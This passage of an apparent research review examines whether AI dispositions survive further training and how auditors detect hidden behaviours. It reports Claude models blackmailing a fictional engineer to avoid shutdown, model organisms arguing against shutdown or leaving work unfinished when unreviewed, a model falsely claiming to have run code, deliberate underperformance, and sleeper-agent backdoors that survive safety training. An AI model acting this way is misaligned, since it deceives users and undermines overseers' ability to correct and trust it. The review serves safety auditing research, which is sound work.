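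Next, Minder and colleagues trained each model on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. In a second version, they added 3,000 safety samples from the earlier post-training, a technique called replay. They measured how often the models chose the option that complied with the constitution, chose a risky action in moral dilemmas, and complied with harmful requests.

Chemistry training alone made every model worse on all three measures. On the constitution and the dilemmas, the two models that had seen reflections from the start still did best. Compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections did not clearly limit the rise. With replay, compliance returned to about 2% in every model, and most of the loss on the other two measures disappeared.

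The model that saw reflections only near the end is a good control for timing, because it trained on the same tokens as the model that saw them throughout, in a different order. The lasting lead of the model that saw them throughout is therefore evidence that values learned early are harder to displace. But a model that kept only 20% of its original lead would still be ahead, so a lasting lead doesn't show that most of it survived. The experiment also tested only one kind of further training, on fairly small models.

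The size of the decline is uncertain because the scoring method changed. After chemistry training, the models could no longer answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, so Minder and colleagues started each answer with a fixed phrase and compared the probabilities of the options. Models scored this way can be compared fairly with each other, but a drop from an earlier score obtained without the phrase could be partly due to the new method.

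Another of their experiments tested whether values learned in pretraining survive post-training, which is itself further training. For each of five articles in the constitution, they removed every post-training example that cited the article, then counted how often the finished model still cited it. The model with early reflections cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate on average. The model without reflections never cited them, because it had not been trained on them. Some of what the first model learned in pretraining evidently carried over to its ordinary answers without any reminder, but most of the behaviour depended on post-training.

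### What replay can establish

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability during later training. Hou, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) that updates for a new task can disturb the internal representations that an old task relies on. Replay counters this by mixing old examples, or imitations of them, into the new data.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared replay with other remedies. They made models safe, then trained them on mathematics, sentiment classification or code. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models easier to misuse even when the new data contained nothing harmful. One remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to the old behaviour:

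$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2,$$

where $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value before the new training, $F_i$ estimates its importance to the old behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another, dark experience replay, stores old prompts together with the scores the old model gave to each possible next token. During new training, it penalises the model for moving away from those scores. It gave the best balance of safety and performance on the new task across three model families.

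A developer who wants to keep a model's answers brief could use either method. Stored scores contain more information than stored answers because they record both where the model stopped and how close it came to continuing a sentence.

However, successful replay doesn't show that a disposition is robustly encoded. A model that stays cautious because 5% of its new data teaches caution is still being trained to be cautious. Its retention shows how easily a developer can maintain the disposition, but measuring how well the original training holds requires further training without replay.

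It is unclear why replay works in the chemistry experiment. Chemistry training had also damaged the models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions, so the 3,000 safety conversations may have helped partly by restoring their general ability to hold a conversation. Replaying 3,000 conversations about ordinary topics instead would separate this effect from that of the safety content.

### Does later training give way to pretraining?

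Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to what pretraining established. They call this elasticity and attribute it to the amount of data behind each behaviour. A model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it well, so they use compression to measure how well the model fits each dataset. In their theory, a small amount of new training worsens the fit to every older dataset in inverse proportion to its size. Up to a constant factor,

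$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{post}}}{\Delta_{\text{pre}}} \approx \frac{|D_{\text{pre}}|}{|D_{\text{post}}|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is how much worse the model fits it after the new training. If pretraining used 3 trillion tokens and post-training 300 million, the fit to the post-training data would worsen about 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, of which the weaker stretches further under the same pull.

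They tested one consequence of the theory, that moving a model back toward its earlier state is easier than moving it forward:

1. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on one dataset and saved it after each third of the data.
2. They collected the answers of these saved versions to new prompts.
3. They trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and compared the training losses.

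Training backward, on answers from less-trained versions of the model, gave a lower loss than training forward in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. The forward loss was between 0.1% and 42% higher. On the safety dataset, the gap was under 3% in six of nine comparisons, so the evidence is consistent but often slight. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are. If less-trained versions write more predictable answers, training on them will give a lower loss even if the model has no tendency to return to its earlier state.

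In a second experiment, whose results are harder to explain away, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on smaller numbers of negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but after the negative reviews they wrote less positively than the others. A stronger initial disposition therefore went with less resistance to further training, much as it did for the hypothetical Model A in the first section. Positivity also fell faster at first in larger models, across a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining. But the negative reviews directly taught the opposite behaviour, so a larger model might have learned it faster without reverting to how it behaved before the positive reviews.

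The theorem describes a model fitted to all the datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. Minder and colleagues' results suggest that order matters. At the 3-billion-parameter scale, training on the same reflections from the start instead of near the end reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by a further 19 percentage points. Their chemistry result fits the broader claim that behaviour from pretraining outlasts behaviour added later, but data volume alone can't explain it.

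### Behaviours that outlast safety training

The best-known evidence that a disposition can survive further training is Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, which is called a backdoor. The backdoor survived several standard kinds of safety training and was more persistent in larger models. Training against prompts that provoked the misbehaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were.

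Later results are less consistent. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that ordinary training made some smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoors. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* then reproduced the original set-up as closely as possible with two open models. Each model repeated a hostile phrase whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers tried to remove this behaviour by training them on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers, neither of which mentioned the trigger.

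The five versions differed in size, optimizer (the algorithm that turns training signals into weight updates) and the source of their normal training answers. For some versions, a model wrote those answers after writing out private reasoning about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers removed that reasoning before training.

| Model | Answers written after reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
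|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

In the replication, the most durable backdoor was in the smaller model. The original study tested the effect of size only under reinforcement learning, so the two results on size don't directly conflict, and the replication covered only two sizes, too few to establish a trend. The behaviour was easier to remove when the model reasoned before answering, the opposite of the original finding. Removing it also noticeably lowered the models' scores on knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

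Backdoors may survive further training better than ordinary dispositions because they are active only when a trigger appears. Training on everyday questions never includes the trigger, so nothing in the new data directly contradicts the backdoor. A tendency toward brevity affects every answer, so every long answer in the new data trains the model away from it. If this is right, the survival of a backdoor is weak evidence that a broad disposition would survive the same training. A researcher could test this by training one model to be brief everywhere and another to be brief only after a trigger, then giving both the same further training.

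### Persistence through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often comes late in a model's training, so a developer needs to know whether a disposition trained earlier survives it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after finding that some Claude models would blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation reduced the average rate of misconduct across three test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma worked equally well with far less data, although these conversations were quite unlike the tests. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports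 a similar benefit from teaching reasons to much smaller models, for behaviours such as expressing concern for animal welfare.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. To see whether such gains last, they prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model:

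- one trained only on general conversations and tasks
- one trained on the constitutional documents and then on the same general data
- one trained on the documents and then on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour
- one trained on the documents and then on answers about the model's own values

All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, the versions that started out better aligned remained so throughout, both in showing admirable behaviour and in avoiding misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues also report that the documents and the reinforcement learning worked better together.

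Because the rewards pushed every version toward harmlessness, the experiment tested whether the first version would catch up, not whether the gains would erode under rewards for something else. Both outcomes would lower retention, but a developer planning months of reinforcement learning on coding has more reason to worry about erosion. The first version also received less training than the others, so it is not a matched control.

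Whether the effects of these methods survive unrelated reinforcement learning remains largely untested. Minder and colleagues list this as an open problem. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that it did not check whether its alignment gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A disposition may survive further training better when the model learns from its own answers. Hou and colleagues report that such methods tend to cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on answers from elsewhere. For example, a model trained to be brief mostly writes brief answers, so learning from them need not make it less brief unless longer answers earn more reward.

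### Suppressed or erased?

Further training can erase a behaviour or only hide it. The pirate experiment is unusually direct evidence of hiding. After pirate training had stopped the models from producing the hostile phrase, the researchers trained them to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. The new examples didn't teach the hostile phrase, so the models must have kept the backdoor throughout the pirate training. The pirate style had masked it, in the sense used in the first section, although this mask was in the weights rather than the prompt.

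Sometimes a backdoor vanished and then came back during the same ordinary training, and the researchers couldn't predict when this would happen. Anyone who stopped measuring at the first reading of zero would have recorded the backdoor as completely lost. This is one reason to measure at intervals and to continue for a while after a behaviour seems to have gone.

Something similar happens with ordinary abilities. Hou and colleagues describe work by Zheng and others on spurious forgetting, in which a model appears to have lost knowledge but has mainly lost the connection between the task and that knowledge. The loss is recoverable, and holding the lowest layers fixed during later training largely prevents it. The models that Minder and colleagues trained on chemistry may be an example. They could no longer reply with a single letter, but their preferred answer could still be read from the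 probabilities they gave to the options.

The distinction between losing something and no longer showing it is less clear for dispositions than for knowledge. A model can know a fact but be unable to state it in the required form. But a model that no longer writes concisely by default has lost at least part of that disposition, even if its weights still contain whatever once produced it. The change in default may be all that matters to someone who only uses the model, but a developer planning more training also needs to know whether the old behaviour could return.

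*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) scores each method on how completely it removes an unwanted behaviour, how far the behaviour returns after more training, and how well the model keeps its general abilities. The additional training uses either data that originally induced the behaviour or reasoning problems meant only to improve capability. If the behaviour returns after training on reasoning problems, that is stronger evidence that the method suppressed it rather than removed it, because the original data could teach the behaviour again. Training toward a behaviour can still help detect it, provided a control model without the behaviour gets the same training.

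A trait can also persist outside the weights. During training, many optimizers keep a running average of recent gradients, the signals that tell each weight which way to move:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the current gradient and $\beta$ sets how slowly old gradients fade. At the common setting of 0.9, a gradient still has 43% of its initial weight in the average after eight more updates. The average therefore continues to push the weights in directions set by data the model is no longer seeing.

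Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, tested whether the optimizer's running average can carry a trait. He trained small models on number sequences written by a model with a preference for owls, and matched controls on sequences from a neutral model. He then copied only the running average from an owl-trained model into its control. The control's outputs didn't change at that moment, but differences in its weights and activations grew as training continued on data without the owl signal. Copying the weights together with the average reproduced the eventual effect on behaviour.

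The effect of further training on the preference depended on the later data. Xu designed three continuations for Qwen2.5-0.5B, all starting from the same stored difference. One reduced the preference (by an average of 0.658), one left it almost unchanged (+0.008) and one increased it (+0.658), as measured by the log-probabilities of target words relative to reference words. Of 42 continuations on randomly ordered data, which were not designed to push the preference either way, 29 increased it and 13 reduced it.

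These experiments used models of about one billion parameters or fewer, and the behavioural effects appeared after only eight or sixteen updates. The experiments don't show that optimizer state matters after thousands of steps. A developer who starts the next stage of training with a fresh optimizer discards the running average but keeps the changes already made to the weights. For a retention test, the simplest precaution is to reset the optimizer for both the trained model and the control.

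## Can a disposition be present when no test prompt shows it?

A disposition can be present even when no test prompt shows it, because the situations that trigger it may be rare or later training may have hidden it. One way to look for one is to train a small part of the model on examples of the behaviour and see how readily the model learns it. Kane and colleagues found that models with a hidden behaviour learned to show it generally with fewer trainable parameters than models without it. But they did not measure how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, and it worked least well on laziness, the behaviour closest to economy of effort.

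### Training a small part of the model

Suppose a model does sloppy work only when its system prompt implies that nobody will check. Its weights already contain what it needs to produce sloppy work, so training only has to widen the conditions under which it does so. In a model that never does sloppy work, training has to create the tendency. If training can change only a few weights, it may be able to widen the conditions for an existing tendency but not create a new one.

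Kane and colleagues call their method limited-parameter fine-tuning. It has five steps:

1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, and a separate set of test prompts.
2. Choose a fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters at random and keep the others fixed.
3. Train for a set number of steps, usually 100. At regular intervals, an LLM judge scores how strongly the model's answers to the test prompts show the behaviour.
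4. Repeat with other values of $p$, including 100%.
5. Do the same with models that lack the behaviour, or with other behaviours that the model is thought to lack.

Some behaviours are hard to instil fully even when every parameter can change. The method therefore divides the score $e(p)$ at the end of training by the score with all parameters trained:

$$R(p) = \frac{e(p)}{e(100\%)}.$$

The first section described Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Kane and colleagues trained it on 500 examples of such claims. They also trained separate copies on two control behaviours, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs. An earlier automated search had found no prompt that produced either one, in more than 900,000 attempts each. Before training, the model scored at most 1 out of 100 on all three behaviours. At $p = 5\%$, $R$ was 0.64 for false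 claims about running code and 0.00 for both controls. If the fully trained model had scored 90, for example, a ratio of 0.64 would mean that the partly trained one scored about 58. Angry answers first appeared at $p = 10\%$ and drug recommendations at 15%. (In the larger models, $p$ is a fraction of the small matrices that LoRA adds, so 5% is a far smaller share of the whole model.)

The difference disappears if $p$ is too small or too large. With very few trainable parameters, no model learns anything. With all of them, a few hundred blatant examples can teach the behaviour to almost any model. An invented example shows the pattern. Let

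$$R(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (p_{0}/p)^2},$$

where $p_0$ is the fraction at which training recovers half the behaviour. Suppose $p_0$ is 3% for a model that has the behaviour and 20% for one that lacks it.

| Parameters trained | Model with the behaviour | Model without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 8% | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

An auditor doesn't know the useful range in advance, so they have to test many fractions. Reporting only the fraction with the largest difference would bring back the problem of multiple comparisons.

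### Five models with a known trigger

Kane and colleagues first tested the method on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One copy endorsed faulty reasoning, one left out obvious risks, one argued against shutting down AI systems, one recommended tempting short-term choices, and one left tasks unfinished. Each copy had a control model trained on the same user requests, always paired with good answers.

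Ten prompts designed to make the models reveal themselves did not distinguish the organisms from the controls. The prompts either asked the model to explain the behaviour and supplied the start of a confession, or gave it a report about "the assistant" to complete. The judge checked whether the model admitted or described the behaviour, so the test measured self-disclosure rather than conduct. An auditor who tried a system prompt about unreviewed answers would probably have exposed the organisms quickly.

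Limited-parameter fine-tuning did separate the organisms from their controls. The training data had 450 examples of the behaviour without the trigger. After training at $p = 5\%$, every organism showed its behaviour more than its control did. The gap was usually largest for $p$ between 3% and 10%.

The controls had received only about half as many training examples as the organisms, so the organisms may simply have been easier to retrain. Kane and colleagues largely removed this concern with a second experiment, in which they trained each of the five organisms on each of the five behaviours. At $p = 5\%$, four organisms showed their own hidden behaviour about as strongly as after full training, but not the other behaviours. If the organisms had been easier to retrain in general, they would have learned the other behaviours quickly too.

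### Why laziness was hard to detect

All five organisms learned laziness poorly from limited training, including the one that already had it. That organism differed from its control, but the gap was largest at 10–50% of parameters, well above the range that worked for most of the other behaviours.

The laziness tasks gave the model a list of 8 to 14 items, such as customer complaints to sort into categories. A lazy answer dealt with roughly 25–60% of them and stopped. If the user requested $N$ items and the model completed $K$, the score was

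$$\min\left(100,\; 250\,\frac{N-K}{N}\right).$$

An answer that sorts six of the ten complaints therefore gets 100, and one that sorts nine gets 25. A terse answer gets 0 if it sorts all ten, so the measure distinguishes laziness from efficiency.

Kane and colleagues suspect that the list format caused the difficulty, since the other four behaviours appear in ordinary prose. One possible reason is that a lazy answer gives fine-tuning very few tokens to learn the behaviour from. An answer that endorses a bad argument does so in nearly every sentence, so most of its tokens teach the behaviour. The six items in a lazy answer look just like the first six in a diligent one. Often only the early stop is different, and the stopping point varies between examples. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a researcher could give the end-of-answer marker more weight in training and check whether the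 laziness organism then learns at a smaller $p$.

A test for brevity could run into the same problem. Some short answers are terse throughout, while others stop before an optional explanation. If the explanation above is right, a tendency toward the first kind would be easier to detect with limited training. Testing both kinds separately, at fractions up to at least 50%, would reduce the risk of missing one.

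### Behaviours that other researchers found or planted

Kane and colleagues designed the five organisms themselves, which may have made the test easier, so they also used models from a public collection, *AuditBench*. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built this collection of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russian interests. They trained each model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and then trained it in one of two ways not to confess.

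"Hidden" has a weaker meaning here, because some of these models flatter users or promote themselves in ordinary conversation but don't admit to it. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each model and make ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool had a second model write varied openings for the target model to complete as plain text, and it raised this rate to 58.0%.

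The collection also includes smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of these and kept the seven that clearly misbehaved when given suitable prompts. They then trained the seven on 200 examples of a behaviour related to the hidden one. The examples for the model that invents citations added a wrong author to a paper whose real author was in the prompt. Those for the model that is sceptical of AI regulation dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly at 10–20% of parameters.

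An auditor may therefore not need to guess a behaviour exactly. But the screening left out models whose behaviour was weak or rare, and those are the ones an auditor would most need help with. The result is also weaker because the control was the original Qwen3-14B, which had received none of the extra training. Training each of the seven models on the other six sets of examples would show whether the effect is specific to the related behaviour.

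Another test used a behaviour that nobody had planted. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, put models under pressure over several turns, for instance by repeatedly rejecting their answers. By the eighth turn, Gemma 3 27B expressed strong distress in over 70% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Its average frustration score rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth, so a single-turn test could easily miss the tendency.

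Kane and colleagues trained Gemma and two models of similar size, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, on distressed answers to puzzles. Gemma became as distressed with 15–25% of the adapter's parameters as with all of them, while the other two fell well short of their own fully trained levels. Gemma also learned distress more readily than two control behaviours, answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. At $p = 5\%$, $R$ was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for the controls.

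That 0.89 partly reflects how $R$ is defined. Gemma scored 15 for distress before this training, 35 with 5% of parameters trained and 39 with all of them, so the untrained model would have an $R$ of about 0.38. Measuring only the gain gives $(35-15)/(39-15)$, or about 0.83, so the conclusion holds. But full training had reached a score of 61 after 20 steps before falling back to 39, and dividing 35 by that peak would give 0.57. Kane and colleagues publish the scores throughout training, which is more informative than the final ratio alone.

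### An easy behaviour or an adaptable model?

A model may learn a behaviour quickly because the behaviour is easy for any model, or because this particular model learns everything quickly. Control models address the first possibility and control behaviours the second. A full test uses both at once. For a target model $M$, a suspected behaviour $B$, a control model $M'$ and a control behaviour $B'$, the quantity of interest is

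$$D = \big[R(M,B) - R(M,B')\big] - \big[R(M',B) - R(M',B')\big].$$

Suppose $M$ reaches 0.8 on the suspected behaviour and 0.6 on the control behaviour, while $M'$ reaches 0.4 and 0.2. Then $D$ is zero. The suspected behaviour is easier for both models, and $M$ learns both behaviours faster, so nothing suggests a hidden disposition. This calculation assumes that the two effects add up, which may not hold for scores near 0 or 1.

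| Experiment | Control models | Control behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Five organisms | A control for each, and the other organisms | The other four behaviours |
| Seven AuditBench models | Original Qwen3-14B | None |
| Gemma's distress | Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B | Greek and birds, in Gemma only |
| False claims about running code | None | Anger and hard drugs |

The experiment on false claims has the most striking numbers but weak controls. The control behaviours were abusing users and recommending hard drugs, which developers usually train models not to do, so limited training on either has to overcome that earlier training. A false claim to have run code looks much like an ordinary helpful answer about code, and many models might learn it at $p = 5\%$. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the false claims and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the control examples, so a difference in writing style could also have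 made one set easier to learn. It would help to run all three behaviours on a similar model that doesn't make false claims about code, and to add a control closer to the target, such as falsely claiming to have checked a website.

The confidence intervals are also too narrow for this purpose. The interval for the 0.64 figure (0.50 to 0.78) covers only the variation between test prompts. Another random choice of parameters could give a different result.

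Testing for brevity would need especially careful controls, because most models can already give short answers when asked. Limited training on short answers might make almost any model brief, whether or not it had an earlier disposition. If further training seems to have removed a model's brevity, a researcher could give that model and a matched control the same limited training on short answers. If the formerly brief model learned faster, that would suggest that some of the old disposition remains in its weights.

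### From eliciting abilities to eliciting behaviours

The method came from research on whether fine-tuning teaches a model a new ability or only brings out one it already has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. A small amount of fine-tuning could bring out the locked abilities without the password.

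Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, then asked how few parameters must be trained for such elicitation. Training 10–100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Such small numbers of parameters can store very little information, which suggests that the pretrained model already had most of the ability.

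In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026), they measure the information learned instead of counting parameters. A model's loss on an example is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer given the model's predictions, so a surprising answer costs more. The excess description length adds up how much worse the model does during training than at the end:

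$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models both start at 2 bits per example and end at 0.1. If the loss falls steadily over 10 examples in one model and over 1,000 in the other, the totals are about 10 bits and 950 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first model probably needed only to be shown what the task was. *Bits That Count* reports this pattern in experiments on arithmetic, reading comprehension and other tasks, where eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one.

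Learning a format can look like learning an ability. A model's score may rise quickly at first only because the model has learned to begin answers with "The answer is". Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. This is harder with behaviours, because style can be part of what the judge scores. Under the rubric for Gemma's distress, for instance, fragmented sentences and capital letters raise the score.

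The research on abilities also differs from the use of limited training to find dispositions, because a model can be able to write angry messages but have no tendency to do so. Kane and colleagues study that tendency, and their method used far more parameters than the research on abilities did, since even 5% of the adapter for a model of Gemma's size amounts to millions. The experiments differ in many ways, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But the findings on abilities only make it plausible that ease of learning reveals a disposition, and the evidence that it does comes mainly from the five organisms.

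### Training models to report their behaviour

Limited-parameter fine-tuning can only test for behaviours that the auditor has thought of. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to get models to name their own behaviours instead. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or always choosing the cheapest home. They then attached the same LoRA adapter to all the copies and trained only the adapter, so that each copy would describe its behaviour when asked. A final round of DPO favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new model derived from Llama 3.3 70B and ask it to describe its behaviours.

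On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of investigations. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, which would reduce the lead to one percentage point. The adapter's effect on models' self-reports is more impressive. With it, 50 of the 56 models gave at least one correct description of their hidden behaviour, although all 56 had been trained not to confess.

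The method's main weakness is that models often falsely claim to have the behaviours used to train the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models trained to hide their abilities by deliberately underperforming. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models that had not been trained to do this. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming on purpose. AuditBench can't fully measure this problem, because every model in it has a behaviour to find.

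The adapter also works better for recent changes than for older dispositions. For two AuditBench behaviours, models correctly reported the behaviour 22% and 26% of the time when it was added to the original model after the adapter was trained. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the behaviour was already in the model that all the training copies were made from. Without an adapter, both rates were 0%. A developer looking for the effects of a particular stage of training should therefore build the adapter from the model as it was before that stage.

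In Qwen3-14B, a minimal adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues take this ease of learning as a sign that the models already have some latent ability to report their behaviour. The adapter may still have taught part of that skill, since its training used hundreds of models. But information about a new model's particular behaviour must come from that model, because the adapter does not change from model to model.

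The two methods could work well together. An introspection adapter can suggest behaviours that an auditor hadn't considered, and the auditor can then use limited-parameter fine-tuning to test each suggestion against controls. The adapter can sometimes also describe when a behaviour occurs, which the fine-tuning doesn't reveal. If the auditor can use that description to write a prompt that produces the behaviour, the evidence becomes much more direct.

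## Can the disposition be found in the model's activations?

Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, and moving the activations along it strengthens or weakens the behaviour. This gives evidence about causes inside the model, which behavioural tests can't provide. But it doesn't show that the training under study instilled the trait, because such directions can form very early in pretraining. What a direction represents can also change with the persona the model has adopted, and narrow training leaves unusually detectable traces that ordinary training may not. Internal evidence is therefore most useful for explaining a tendency that behavioural tests have already found.

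### Computing and using a direction

The activations at one layer and token position are a list of numbers, often several thousand, so they define a point in a space with that many dimensions. If answers with a trait tend to lie in a different part of the space from answers without it, the arrow from one group's average to the other's is the trait direction. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, compute it in four steps:

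1. They write opposing prompts, some that elicit the trait and some that suppress it, and sample answers to both.
2. An LLM judge scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and they discard answers that fail on either.
3. They record the activations at one layer and average them over the tokens of each answer.
4. They subtract the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it.

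In symbols,

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}, \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $\bar{h}^{+}$ and $\bar{h}^{-}$ are the two averages and $\hat{v}$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. Researchers can then do three things with an activation $h$:

- A probe reads the trait from the projection $h\cdot\hat{v}$, which measures how far $h$ lies along the direction, and compares it with a threshold.
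- Steering adds a multiple of the direction, giving $h + a\hat{v}$.
- Removal subtracts the projection, giving $h - (h\cdot\hat{v})\,\hat{v}$.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions and averaged (4, 3) for brief answers and (1, −1) for long ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{v}$ is (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt produces the activation (2, 1).

| Operation | Calculation | Result |
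|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 | Projection of 2.0 |
| Steering with $a = 2$ | (2, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) | (3.2, 2.6), projection of 4.0 |
| Removal | (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6), projection of 0 |

The average projection is 4.8 for brief answers and −0.2 for long ones. A probe with its threshold halfway between them, at 2.3, would narrowly predict a long answer, and steering would move the activation to the brief side. Removal sets every activation's projection to zero, so the groups no longer differ along this direction. Zero is close to the average for long answers here, but if the averages had been 14.8 and 9.8, removal would have pushed every activation far outside its normal range, and that alone might have changed the model's behaviour. Setting the projection to the overall average instead of zero avoids this problem.

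### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe with many adjustable parameters can learn a task almost by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this, using probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

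A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference, called selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence about the activations because the network could memorise arbitrary tags nearly as well as it could predict real ones.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task differs too much from the real one. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in the real task, but its random tag in the control task never changes, so the best strategy there is to memorise each word's tag. This makes it hard to say how much selectivity is enough, though comparing two probes on the same data is still informative.

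When probing for a disposition, a good control preserves the shortcuts that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's reasoning would help it answer directly. Activations from early positions helped more often, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising the position. One control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which left that shortcut intact. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

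The same method would work for brevity. Suppose a model answers coding questions briefly and writes long letters. A probe could predict length by detecting the subject, and this shortcut may also explain why Sadasivan's cooking probe failed on fresh prompts. To test for it, a researcher could shuffle the "brief" and "long" labels within each subject and train a control probe on the shuffled labels. If the real probe's AUC were 0.80 and the control's 0.75, the real probe would mostly be detecting the subject.

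Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides, uses information by removing it from the model's activations. A probe identified whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced that accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%.

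BERT's accuracy was high in that test because it could see the word it was predicting. With the word hidden, removing the phrase information lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points, so BERT may have used that information slightly. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.09) with the effect of removing the property, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Similarly, a probe that predicts answer length might be detecting how difficult the question is, while something else in the model determines when the answer stops.

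### Controls for steering and removal

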